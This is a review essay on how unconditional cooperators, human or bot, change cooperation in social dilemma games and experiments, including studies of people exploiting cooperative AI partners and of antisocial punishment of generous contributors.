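*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same three games with two kinds of player. Ordinary players move towards whichever choice currently gives the higher payoff, while "willed" players choose a goal and pursue it without recalculating. A willed cooperator who never gives up is an unconditional cooperator, but Huang and colleagues distinguish will from zealotry because a willed player may commit for only a limited time.

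In their prisoner's dilemma, only the willed cooperators cooperate. In the snowdrift game, ordinary players cut back by exactly as much as the willed cooperators add, so the total stays the same. If 50 percent of the population would cooperate without willed players, and 20 percent now always cooperate, ordinary players supply only the other 30 percentage points. They make up 80 percent of the population, so the share of them who cooperate falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Once willed cooperators make up more than half of the population, no ordinary player cooperates, and each additional willed cooperator raises the total again.

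In the stag hunt, ordinary players all cooperate if the willed cooperators alone exceed the tipping point. A smaller number can still help, because chance fluctuations may then push cooperation past that point. The average wait for this to happen falls exponentially as willed cooperators are added. If the tipping point is 50 percent, the gain from cooperating rises linearly with the share of cooperators, and the wait without willed cooperators is 10,000 units of time, then by Huang and colleagues' formula, 10 percent willed cooperators would cut the wait to roughly 360 units, and 20 percent to about 30.

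### When three of five must contribute

Many joint efforts resemble a stag hunt at first and a snowdrift game later. Suppose five people each decide whether to contribute to a project that is worth 10 to each of them, but only if at least three contribute. Contributing costs 1. A selfish player's contribution decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other four contribute, so the player should contribute if the chance of that is more than 10 percent.

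If each ordinary player contributes with probability x, the chance of being decisive is:

| Unconditional cooperators among the other four | Chance of being decisive | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6x²(1 − x)² | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 3x(1 − x)² | 24.3% | 9.6% |
| 2 | (1 − x)² | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When the others rarely contribute, a selfish player has no reason to contribute alongside four ordinary players. Replacing one of the four with an unconditional cooperator gives the selfish player a good reason to contribute, because the group is usually short of contributors and the cooperator brings it closer to the threshold. When the others contribute 80 percent of the time, the same replacement lowers the chance that the selfish player's contribution is decisive to just under 10 percent. Contributing is then no longer worthwhile, because the group usually has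 enough contributors without the selfish player.

In a group of n players that needs k contributions, replacing one ordinary player with an unconditional cooperator strengthens everyone else's incentive if

x < (k − 1) / (n − 1)

and weakens it if x is higher. The dividing line here is one half. If all five had to contribute, it would be 1, so an unconditional cooperator could never weaken the incentive. If one contribution were enough, it would be 0, and a single unconditional cooperator would leave nobody else with a reason to contribute.

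*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* classifies these games similarly. A game that needs only one contributor is a volunteer's dilemma, and one that needs everyone to contribute is a stag hunt. A game with a threshold in between is a prisoner's dilemma if contributing costs too much. In the group of five, the chance of being decisive never exceeds 37.5 percent, so nobody would contribute at a cost of 4. With one unconditional cooperator, the chance can reach 44 percent, so contributing is worthwhile for some values of x.

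With the original cost of 1, selfish players contribute more often as long as their chance of being decisive is above 10 percent, and less often when it is below. That gives these long-run results for the group of five:

| Unconditional cooperators in the group | Rate above which contributions grow | Rate at which ordinary players settle | Average contributors, out of five | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
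| 0 | 15% | 85% | 4.2 | 97% |
| 1 | 4% | 80% | 4.2 | 97% |
| 2 | 0% | 68% | 4.1 | 97% |
| 3 | Never grow | 0% | 3 | 100% |

It becomes much easier to get the group started, and the ordinary players later contribute less. This does no harm here, because a fourth or fifth contribution is useful only as insurance against someone else not contributing. With three unconditional cooperators, the other two members contribute nothing and the group always succeeds. The unconditional cooperators make all the contributions, but each still comes out ahead by 9.

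### When extra contributions still count

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a game in which a group needs a minimum number of contributors, but contributions beyond that threshold are still useful, in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*. Dolan (2026) explains the rules in *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Players form random groups of a fixed size, and each contributes either one unit or nothing. If enough of them contribute, the total is multiplied and shared as in an ordinary public goods game. Otherwise the contributors lose what they put in.

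The players meet only once and anonymously, and ordinary players cannot tell zealots from other contributors. Dong and colleagues assume that, in the infinite population, whichever choice earns more on average steadily spreads among the ordinary players.

They found that zealots make it easier for cooperation to start but reduce the level at which it settles. An example based on the rules Dolan describes shows why. Suppose groups have five members, at least three must contribute one unit each, and the multiplier is 4. A player whose contribution completes the threshold receives a fifth of 12 units, or 2.4, and so gains 1.4. A player who contributes after the threshold is met gets back only 0.8 of that unit and loses 0.2, while one whose contribution leaves the group short loses the whole unit.

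Averaged over all the groups a player might join, contributing pays when between 41 and 82 percent of the whole population contributes. Below that range, too many groups fail, and above it too many succeed without the player's help. Zealots count towards both percentages, so fewer ordinary players have to contribute to reach either one:

| Zealots in the population | Ordinary players who must contribute before contributions grow | Ordinary players who contribute in the long run |
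|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% | 80% |
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 30% | 16% | 74% |
| 45% | 0% | 66% |

Unconditional cooperators lower the barrier to starting cooperation much more than they reduce later participation. When they make up 30 percent of the population, the share of ordinary players needed to start cooperation falls by 25 percentage points, and the share who contribute in the long run falls by 8.

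In this example, zealots reduce only the ordinary players' participation, not the "overall participation" that Dolan describes as falling. As long as zealots make up less than 82 percent of the population, the overall share of contributors settles at 82 percent, just as it would without them. Zealots help most when a population is stuck with no contributions, because enough of them can get ordinary players to start contributing. In a population that is already cooperating, they replace some of the ordinary contributors without raising the total.

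Dong and colleagues also found that zealots can make the outcome independent of how many ordinary players contribute at the start. Either contributors and free riders always end up coexisting, as in the last row of the table, or everyone ends up contributing. In the example, everyone ends up contributing if the multiplier is 6 and zealots make up more than about 29 percent of the population, because each contribution beyond the threshold then returns more than it costs.

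The same combination of benefit and drawback largely persists in very large finite populations, but in smaller ones Dong and colleagues found that unconditional cooperators either made little difference or consistently increased cooperation. A small committee might therefore benefit from its most reliable members without the others contributing less, if its members learned as the model's players do.

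### Hunters who do not change their minds

Huang and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt that takes time. Hunters move around a 20-by-20 grid and can each catch only one animal. A hare is worth 1 to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 5 per required hunter, but only if all the required hunters reach it. The willed hunters head for a stag and never reconsider. The others estimate from everyone's movements which animals they are after, and keep recalculating which hunt will gain them the most.

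The effect of the willed hunters depended on how many hunters each stag required:

| Hunters required | Effect of adding willed hunters on the group's payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Lowers it |
| 3 or 4 | A few raise it, too many lower it |
| 5 or 6 | Raises it steadily |
| 7 or more | Raises it only once there are enough of them |

Ordinary hunters could easily coordinate in pairs, so the willed hunters' inflexibility brought no benefit. When a stag required five or six hunters, some had to set off before they could be sure enough others would follow. These results measure the group's earnings and don't show whether the ordinary hunters went after stags less often, because a willed hunter can lower the group's payoff just by waiting for a stag that nobody else is hunting.

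### When zealots feed the neighbours

When everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else, unconditional cooperators benefit everyone equally. But if people interact only with their neighbours, the benefits go only to those nearby, and this can stop cooperation from spreading.

Cooperators in such models survive by forming clusters. Suppose each player on a square grid plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, with R = 1, T = 1.6 and S = P = 0. A cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A defector just outside has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.6. If it copies the highest earner nearby, the defector starts cooperating and the cluster grows. If a zealot stands on the defector's other side, the defector earns 3.2 and has no reason to change.

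Dolan reports that in a 2023 simulation of spatial public goods games, published in *Chaos*, a moderate share of zealots (players who always cooperate) lowered overall cooperation because they gave nearby free riders easy rewards and blocked clusters of ordinary cooperators from expanding. Zealots increased cooperation only when there were many of them.

Hong Zhang reports a similar result for a spatial prisoner's dilemma in *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*. Stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors both kept cooperative clusters from expanding, and the stubborn cooperators had the larger effect. A little noise helped counteract this. In the example above, noise would mean that a defector sometimes copied a lower earner, and so could still join the cluster.

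In networks with hubs, where a few players have very many neighbours, zealots can instead increase cooperation. Cardillo and Masuda simulated 1,000 players with an average of six neighbours. When everyone had a similar number of neighbours, zealots had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma. With hubs, cooperation increased markedly once zealots exceeded about a quarter of the population. (The paper gives S = 0.5 for this simulation, which would make the game hawk-dove by its definitions, so a minus sign is probably missing.) In the hawk-dove game, more zealots reduced cooperation among the others in every kind of network.

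The result for hubs depends on adding up a player's earnings from all neighbours. A cooperator with 50 neighbours can then earn more than a defector with three, which makes others more likely to copy the cooperator. When Cardillo and Masuda used average earnings per neighbour instead, the results changed for networks with hubs but stayed much the same for the other networks. The simulations therefore apply best to situations where having more contacts makes people better off.

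Position can also matter because players influence each other's opinions. In *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), players hold opinions about cooperation and choose whether to cooperate. A simulation on the real social network of a village in Malawi settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors, but everyone came to cooperate when the 15 best-connected players, measured by their links to other well-connected players, always cooperated and argued for cooperation. These players influence others' opinions directly, so they have more ways to persuade people than a zealot whom others only copy.

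### What experiments with people have tested

Existing experiments bear more directly on the prisoner's dilemma prediction than on the others. If people behaved like the ordinary players in Huang and colleagues' analysis, everyone except the unconditional cooperators would defect. But in the linear public goods experiments, where selfish players have the same incentive not to contribute, groupmates of a planted contributor kept contributing and seem to have given slightly more than they would have without one.

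The best-known human evidence for a tipping point comes from an experiment published in 2018 by Centola and colleagues, in which planted group members consistently used an alternative to an established name. According to Dolan, they overturned the convention once they made up about 25 percent of the group. This supports the idea that a committed minority can tip a group that is trying to coordinate. But everyone in a naming game wants to use the same name as the others, and switching to the new name involves no sacrifice for the group. Because players had nothing to free ride on, the experiment could not show whether a committed minority also encourages others to contribute less. Cardillo and Masuda call for a similar experiment with the games they studied.

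Stag hunt experiments without planted cooperators suggest caution about the exact tipping points. In *Coordination on Networks* (2013), Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues had people play the game in two kinds of network, one made of tightly knit groups and one random. Simulations had predicted that players would reach the better outcome more often in the first, but they did not. The simulations assumed that players choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, and people did not simply do that. When the researchers replaced this rule with the one people had used, the simulations matched the experiment.

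Dong and colleagues' threshold game has had no such check, since they used only equations and simulations. *How Consistent Contributors Inspire Individuals to Cooperate*, a 2019 threshold experiment, came close to testing the same idea by adding a computerised steady contributor to a group of four students. But the researchers also raised the threshold from two to three when the computer joined, which removed the change in incentives that should make people hold back.

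Leaving the threshold at two would test both effects together. If the group receives a fixed return, a student in a group without the computer is decisive when exactly one of the other three students contributes. With the computer, the student is decisive only when none of those three contributes. If students contribute half the time, the computer lowers the chance of being decisive from 37.5 percent to 12.5 percent, so selfish students should contribute less. If students contribute less than a quarter of the time, the computer raises that chance, so selfish students should contribute more. Conditional cooperators might contribute more in both cases, because they would see someone else contributing in every round.

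## Do people respond the same way when the steady cooperator is a machine?

People usually cooperate less with a partner they know is a program than with one they believe is a person, even when the two behave identically. The size of this difference helps explain why people match steady cooperators. People who want to repay a kind person have no reason to repay a program, while those who cooperate out of habit or because they misunderstand the game should treat both alike.

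### What a computer partner can test

Cooperating with a program costs a player as much as cooperating with a person, but if the program receives no money, only the experimenter gains, by paying out less. Concern for the partner's welfare therefore cannot explain why people cooperate with such a program. Self-interest can still explain it if the program responds to what people do, as Andreoni and Miller's tit-for-tat computers did, but not if the program always cooperates.

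An experiment isolates how people respond to a machine only if all of a person's partners are programs. In a public goods group of three people and one program, each person's contribution still helps the other two people, and the program may affect what the people expect of one another.

People may also find it hard to treat a program as just a mechanism. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants did not believe that bots want money, but they did believe that bots are programmed to act as if they do. Someone who thinks this way might bargain with a bot as they would with a person.

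### Fairness or confusion?

Researchers have used computer partners mainly to settle a dispute about why people contribute in public goods games and why they contribute less over time. One view is that people contribute because they care about fairness, and give less as conditional cooperators become disappointed in one another. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and several colleagues argue that many contributors misunderstand how to earn the most, and contribute less as they learn.

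Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, cite two kinds of earlier evidence that players are confused. People grouped with computers still adjusted their contributions to what the computers gave, though fairness to a computer makes little sense. In "black box" experiments, where participants did not know they were playing with other people, contributions fell much as they usually do.

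*Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two replies. Colin Camerer suggested that people may have felt the black box was reciprocating. Guangrong Wang and colleagues gave participants more information and more time beforehand, and did not find the pattern of cooperation expected if people were confused.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to avoid such objections by keeping the ordinary game and changing only what people saw after each round. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Depending on their group, they saw what its members had contributed, their own earnings, both or neither. Everyone also made one decision before these rounds and another afterwards, each with three computers that they knew would choose at random.

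Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster in groups that saw only earnings than in groups that saw only their average contribution, a difference of nearly 3 of the 20 tokens by the ninth round. If everyone had understood the payoffs, the two kinds of information should have had much the same effect, because players could have worked out one from the other. For example, a player who gives 10 tokens and earns 22 must be in a group that gave 30 in total, because 20 − 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22.

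This is good evidence that something besides disappointment with others drives the decline. Learning is the obvious candidate, but displaying earnings on a screen may also make people think more about money. Keiffer and Deutsch's decomposed games showed that presenting the same payoffs differently can matter a great deal.

The dispute also affects how we should expect a steady contributor to change a group's behavior. Suppose a confused player gives 10 tokens in one round and nothing in the next. The change saves the player 6 tokens, but if the others' total falls from 40 to 25 at the same time, the player earns 30 in both rounds and doesn't learn that giving reduces earnings. A groupmate who always gives the same amount makes such coincidences rarer. Confused players should then discover sooner that giving is costly, and contributions should fall faster, but the opposite tended to happen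 in groups with planted contributors.

Another kind of confusion would produce the observed effect. Some people may wrongly think that the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute, as it does in many real situations, and so follow a steady contributor in the hope of earning more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants about this mistake after the game, and report widespread confusion and selfishness.

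### Fifteen partners in a row who always cooperate

Shen and colleagues used unconditional cooperators to test the two explanations in a prisoner's dilemma with 964 students in Kunming, China. Students met a new partner in every round. If both players cooperated, each gained 2 tokens, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 4 tokens and the cooperator lost 2. Each token was worth half a yuan.

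In the main experiment, 122 students played 90 rounds in blocks of 15. In some blocks they played one another, and in the rest every partner was a program that always cooperated. In half of these blocks, the students were told nothing about their partners. In the other half, the screen described each partner as "a player who consistently chooses Strategy 1", the cooperative choice, without mentioning that the player was a program. A separate group of 120 students played 15 rounds with the same program and were told on screen that it was a bot and could not receive money from them. Another 242 students went through the same conditions with a lower benefit from cooperation.

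| Partners | Average cooperation | First round | Last round | Average with lower benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 14.3% | 27% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Steady cooperators, no information | 31.3% | 22% | 31% | 24.2% |
| Steady cooperators, "player" on screen | 32.8% | 30% | 33% | 27.2% |
| Steady cooperators, "bot" on screen | 17.3% | 18% | 18% | 11.0% |

Steady cooperators more than doubled cooperation when the students could take them for people. When the students knew the cooperators were bots, cooperation was not significantly higher than among students who played one another. Almost the entire response to steady cooperation therefore seems to depend on the students thinking that the cooperators could be people. This is hard to reconcile with the table experiment by Katuščák and Miklánek, in which confusion and similar factors explained about two thirds of conditional cooperation.

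The comparison has some weaknesses. The students who met bots had played no earlier blocks, while the others had already played up to 75 rounds. The students who met bots also learned both that their partner was a program and that it could receive no money, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Some of the other students may have suspected that 15 cooperative partners in a row were not real people. If so, the true difference between people and programs is larger than the table shows.

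Steady cooperation also left the cooperator worse off. At these cooperation rates, a steady cooperator lost about 0.7 tokens per round, while the students paired with one gained about 3.3. Students who played one another gained about 0.3 each. A steady cooperator would have needed partners who cooperated 57 percent of the time to gain as much as students who played one another.

### Does this refute both explanations?

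Shen and colleagues conclude that neither concern for others nor confusion alone can explain the results. Their case against confusion is stronger than their case against concern for others. Students who did not understand the payoffs should have cooperated at similar rates whoever the partner was, but cooperation rates differed by partner.

Their first argument against concern for others is that even students who knew their partner would cooperate did so only a third of the time. But concern for others comes in degrees, and that rate is about what one would expect if some people care enough to cooperate and most do not. By the formula for the sequential prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in this game requires giving the partner's payoff a weight of at least one third. When the required weight was similar in the sequential games, roughly a third to two fifths of strategies matched the first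 mover. The same reply applies to their second argument, that the students earned far more than the steady cooperators did.

They also argue that if beliefs about others mattered, telling students about the partner's commitment should have raised cooperation, but it made no significant difference. However, students who weren't told saw their partner's choice after every round and could soon guess the next one. In the first round, before they had seen any choices, 22 percent of them cooperated, compared with 30 percent of those who had been told. By the last round the gap had almost closed.

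Finally, they point out that students cooperated about as often with known bots as with one another. But cooperation between students fell from 27 to 10 percent, while cooperation with bots stayed at about 18 percent. Students have some reason to be kind to one another but little reason to expect kindness in return, whereas they have little reason to be kind to a bot but some reason to expect it to cooperate. These differences could easily offset each other, so we can't infer anything about concern for others from the similar averages.

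It is unclear why the 18 percent cooperated with bots, since they gave up a yuan each time and benefited no other participant. They may have been confused, but if so, 15 rounds of feedback did not correct this, although their share did fall from 19 to 13 percent in the version with the lower benefit. They may also have cooperated out of habit or because they wanted to think of themselves as cooperative.

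Shen and colleagues also measured social motives with a questionnaire about dividing points. Prosocial students cooperated 19 percent of the time with other students, 48 percent with steady cooperators labelled on screen as players, and 28 percent with known bots. For individualists, the figures were 8, 17 and 12 percent. The response is largest among people who already lean towards cooperation, as in the experiments on pairs. But the students who had met bots answered a version of the questionnaire in which the other party was a bot that received nothing, so "prosocial" has a slightly different meaning for them.

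### When only some partners are steady

In another part of the study, 480 students met a mixture of steady cooperators and other students. Each student played one block without information and one in which the screen pointed out the steady cooperators, again as players. The percentages show how often students cooperated:

| Chance of meeting a steady cooperator | No information | With steady cooperators on the screen | With other partners in the same block |
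|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 25.2% | 19.1% |

Students who knew they were facing a steady cooperator cooperated about a quarter of the time, no matter how common such partners were. When they didn't know what kind of partner they had, they cooperated more as steady cooperators became more common. Both patterns make sense if people respond to what they expect their current partner to do.

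Shen and colleagues conclude that a minority of steady cooperators can raise cooperation, especially if others know about their commitment. But students mostly directed the extra cooperation at the steady cooperators themselves. When a quarter of partners were steady, students cooperated with everyone else 13.3 percent of the time, no more than the 14.3 percent in the main experiment when there were none. The effect also didn't last in that experiment, and students generally cooperated less and less once they went back to playing one another.

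The lowest figure in the table, 11 percent, is significantly below 14.3 percent. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that a few unannounced steady cooperators can do harm. A few cooperative partners might tempt people to defect without persuading them that cooperation is normal. But the evidence for harm is weak, because the two figures come from different students with different amounts of earlier play.

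### The same program, with and without a human label

Two larger American experiments held the partner's behaviour constant and changed only whether the partner was labelled a person or a machine. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 adults play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Every partner was a program, but half of the participants believed theirs was a person. Each program always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or chose at random.

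In both experiments, people cooperated less with a steady cooperator they knew to be a bot, and the gap widened over the rounds. This resembles the growing exploitation of Lave's "Gandhi strategy", and people seem to exploit such a partner more readily when they think it isn't a person. Even so, people who knew they were playing with a bot cooperated more with the steady one than with one that chose at random. Steadiness had no such effect in Kunming, perhaps because people in these experiments had the same partner for all ten rounds and could not be sure that it would never retaliate.

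Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner who really was a person. Participants whose first partner had always cooperated went on to cooperate more with the new one than those whose first partner had chosen at random. Their odds of cooperating (the chance that they cooperated divided by the chance that they defected) were 1.86 times as high in the first experiment and 1.60 times as high in the second. This effect did not depend on whether the first partner was supposedly human. In the second experiment, it faded by about the third round.

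But having met a bot of any kind lowered the odds of cooperating with the new partner, multiplying them by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. Together, the two effects multiply the odds by 0.89 and 1.18, so someone who had met a steadily cooperative bot was about as likely to cooperate with the next person as someone who had met a supposed human choosing at random. These estimates control for how much the participants themselves had cooperated in the first ten rounds, so they leave out any effect that works through habit.

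Harrell and Traeger suspected that having a bot as a partner lowers empathy, and that the lower empathy carries over to the next person. In the second experiment, participants who were about to play a bot reported less empathy towards their partner, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. In the first experiment, people who had met a bot were more likely to doubt that the next partner was real, which could also explain why they cooperated less. That difference disappeared in the second experiment, but cooperation still dropped.

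### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this with American participants in several one-shot games. In their Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

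Participants who moved second were about as likely to expect cooperation from an AI (83 percent) as from a person (79 percent). But after the first player had trusted them, 75 percent shared the money with a person and only 34 percent with an AI. Mistrust could not explain the difference, because they already knew what the first player had done.

Participants took advantage of the AI when it earned them money, but a wish to beat it doesn't seem to be the reason either. In a stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the cooperator but earns less than by cooperating. Participants rarely did this to an AI, and their overall cooperation rates were similar, at 86 percent with people and 80 percent with AI.

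In the LMU Munich press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, predicts that people will exploit a robot once they realise that it will be "cooperative no matter what". The experiment did not include such a robot. Its AI cooperated only as often as people in the same role had, and the instructions described it as an AI under development to weigh outcomes somewhat as people do. The results concern a single act of cooperation by a machine that might not have cooperated. The experiments by Shen and by Harrell and Traeger are closer to the case Deroy describes, and their results fit the prediction.

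The reaction is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan:

| Game | Country | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
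| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The 10-point gap in the Japanese Trust game could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate tendency to exploit machines. There is better evidence that this tendency is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game.

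Students in Kunming responded very differently to bots and supposed people, so geography alone poorly predicts how people respond to machines. However, the Chinese students knew that the bot would get no money, and the Japanese participants were not reminded of this.

### A language model that can talk

The machine partners described so far did not communicate with participants. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no known last round, either against one another or against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The model started by cooperating and rarely defected first. Participants cooperated with it 49 percent of the time when they could not communicate with it, and 84 percent when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

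People cooperated no less with the model than with another person when they chatted with their partner before every round. People also cooperated more with O'Grady's simulated partners when a note accompanied the partners' choices. A steady cooperator's silence may therefore have been part of the problem in many older experiments.

People may have cooperated at high rates here out of self-interest rather than concern for the model. In a repeated game without a known end, a selfish player has good reason to cooperate with a partner that might retaliate, and the rules allowed GPT-5.2 to defect in response to a defection.

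The paper also reports that people tended to reciprocate with a human partner and to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. This would reverse the usual roles, making the person the unconditional cooperator. But when a partner rarely defects first, it is hard to tell whether people are cooperating unconditionally or playing tit-for-tat.

### Bots that cooperate and bots that rearrange a network

In a network, a steady cooperator might do more by changing who interacts with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed bots in networks of 16 people who played 30 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, people either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or did nothing. After each round, a few pairs could make or break a link.

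In the main experiment, each person had one bot as a neighbour in addition to four or five people, and did not know it was a bot. Bots that simply cooperated every time did not noticeably change the usual decline, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat. Other bots also cooperated every time, but offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link:

| Bots | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
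|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered changes to links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered a new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots in the last three rows were equally generous, so the differences came from the links. Introducing people to cooperators exposed the cooperators to defectors. Helping people leave defectors let cooperators cluster together and eventually earn more than the defectors.

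The bots that only cooperated failed to raise cooperation, whereas the planted contributors in Suri and Watts raised giving in networks of a similar density. These results may not conflict, because the bot experiment could easily have missed an effect of the expected size. If people respond by about a fifth of what one neighbour adds, and ordinary neighbours cooperate about half the time, a bot that always cooperates should raise cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The experiment had eight groups per condition, and initial cooperation varied between groups by about 13 points. The bots were also added as extra neighbours rather than replacing people, so each one made cooperating 5 cents more expensive.

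Shirado and Christakis told some participants which neighbours were bots, but only in the version where the bots offered them the chance to cut links to defectors. The offers worked just as well when participants knew they came from bots. People may exploit a known machine's generosity and still find its suggestions useful, since leaving a defector benefits them whoever suggests it.

A single bot with five links also raised cooperation in a second experiment. It cut its links to neighbours who defected and linked to people who cooperated, so it was closer to Mobilia's facilitators, who help only cooperators, than to an unconditional cooperator.

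### Samaritan AI

Zimmaro and colleagues (2024) use an evolutionary model to compare two kinds of helpful AI in a population of people who play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with each other and with AI players. A "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, including defectors, while a "discriminatory" AI helps only those who cooperate. The Samaritan AI produces more cooperation than the discriminatory AI when selection is weak, but less when selection is strong.

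This division is much like the one between Masuda's zealots, who spread cooperation only if others copy them, and Mobilia's facilitators, who make cooperating advantageous. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis model programmed agents scattered through a social network and find that an intermediate number of them promotes cooperation best.

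The human experiments give mixed evidence on the assumption about copying. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that people may follow the choices of players they know to be programs. But the students in Kunming hardly copied always-cooperating players they knew to be bots. If people generally react like that, a Samaritan AI would need either to pass as human under weak selection or to influence people in some other way, such as by talking to them.

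### When other people may be using AI

AI can also affect cooperation when all the players are people. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied participants who could not use AI themselves. Some knew that other group members were allowed to. That knowledge alone lowered contributions in a public goods game and effort in a weakest-link game.

A groupmate who may consult an AI is still a person who keeps the money, so concern for that person's welfare remains a reason to give. But possible AI use makes several contributions harder to predict, which is almost the reverse of having a committed cooperator, who removes doubt about at least one. Participants expected smaller contributions from groupmates who might use AI, thought smaller contributions appropriate, and felt more distant from them.

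The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same. People therefore seem to have remained willing to match others' contributions, but expected those contributions to be lower. Similarly, Zurich students' expectations fell over ten rounds while their contribution tables did not change. A visible steady contributor might offset some of that pessimism, provided the others believe that the contributor is a person, or at least that the contributions will continue.

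## Do people resent those who always contribute?

Group members sometimes want to punish or expel the person who gives most, even though that person's contributions make them richer. Usually only a minority react this way, and they seem more likely to when they care how they look beside the generous member. This hostility affects cooperation most when people can act on it, because anyone who follows the generous member's example may then be punished or expelled too.

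### Giving much and taking little

The psychologists Craig Parks and Asako Stone found this reaction by accident while studying how groups tolerate members who abuse a public good. Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds* describes the design. The 104 students each believed they were in a group of five, but a computer played the other four members. Everyone received 10 points and could put any number of them into a bank. The experimenters doubled the bank, and each member could then take out up to a quarter of it. The experimenters doubled whatever was left before the next round. At the end, points became tickets in a lottery for meal coupons. Three of the simulated members gave and took moderate amounts, while the fourth usually did something more extreme.

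The students then said whether they wanted each member to stay or leave. They wanted to be rid of a member who gave little and took a lot, and were indifferent to members who took as much as they gave. A member who gave a lot and took little was as unpopular as the selfish one. According to Washington State University, where Parks worked, most students did not want to work with the generous member again.

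Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, report three further studies. Two replicated the result and ruled out the possibility that students thought the generous member was confused or unpredictable. In the last, the researchers asked students for their reasons. Nearly two thirds of the answers were about comparison, such as "He makes us all look bad". About a third were objections that the member was too different from everyone else, and one student would have accepted the behaviour if anyone else in the group had done it. A few students suspected that the member planned to take more later. Parks and Stone warn that students gave these reasons after stating their preference and may have been rationalising it (quoted in The Stranger's *Take your generosity and shove it buddy*, 2010).

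This generous member also declined the benefit, which a steady contributor in the linear public goods game cannot do. Some students evidently objected to the refusal itself. *People hate generosity* (Grossman, 2010) cites a report in *The Economist* that one of the two main complaints was "If you give a lot, you should use a lot". Students might have resented a member less if that member had given everything but taken an ordinary share.

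### Paying to punish high contributors

In many public goods experiments, players can spend money to reduce one another's earnings. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports such a game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each member received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member (an MPCR of 0.4). In the punishment rounds, members saw what each of the others had given and could then assign each of them up to 10 deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and targets did not learn who had punished them.

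Herrmann and colleagues call punishment "antisocial" if the target gave at least as much as the punisher. Its share of all punishment ranged from 6 percent in Melbourne to 48 percent in Muscat, according to Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*. The table shows average contributions in the four cities with the least antisocial punishment and the four with the most, in increasing order:

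| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, the first four cities averaged 7.8 tokens and the last four 8.4, so students in the last four were no less willing to contribute. With punishment, the averages were 16.0 and 8.6. Across all 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

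These are correlations, and low cooperation may partly cause antisocial punishment. People in cities that later had a lot of antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round with the punishment option, before anyone had been punished. But the link also appeared among groups in the same city. For groups that started at the same level and punished free riders equally, each extra point of average antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per person.

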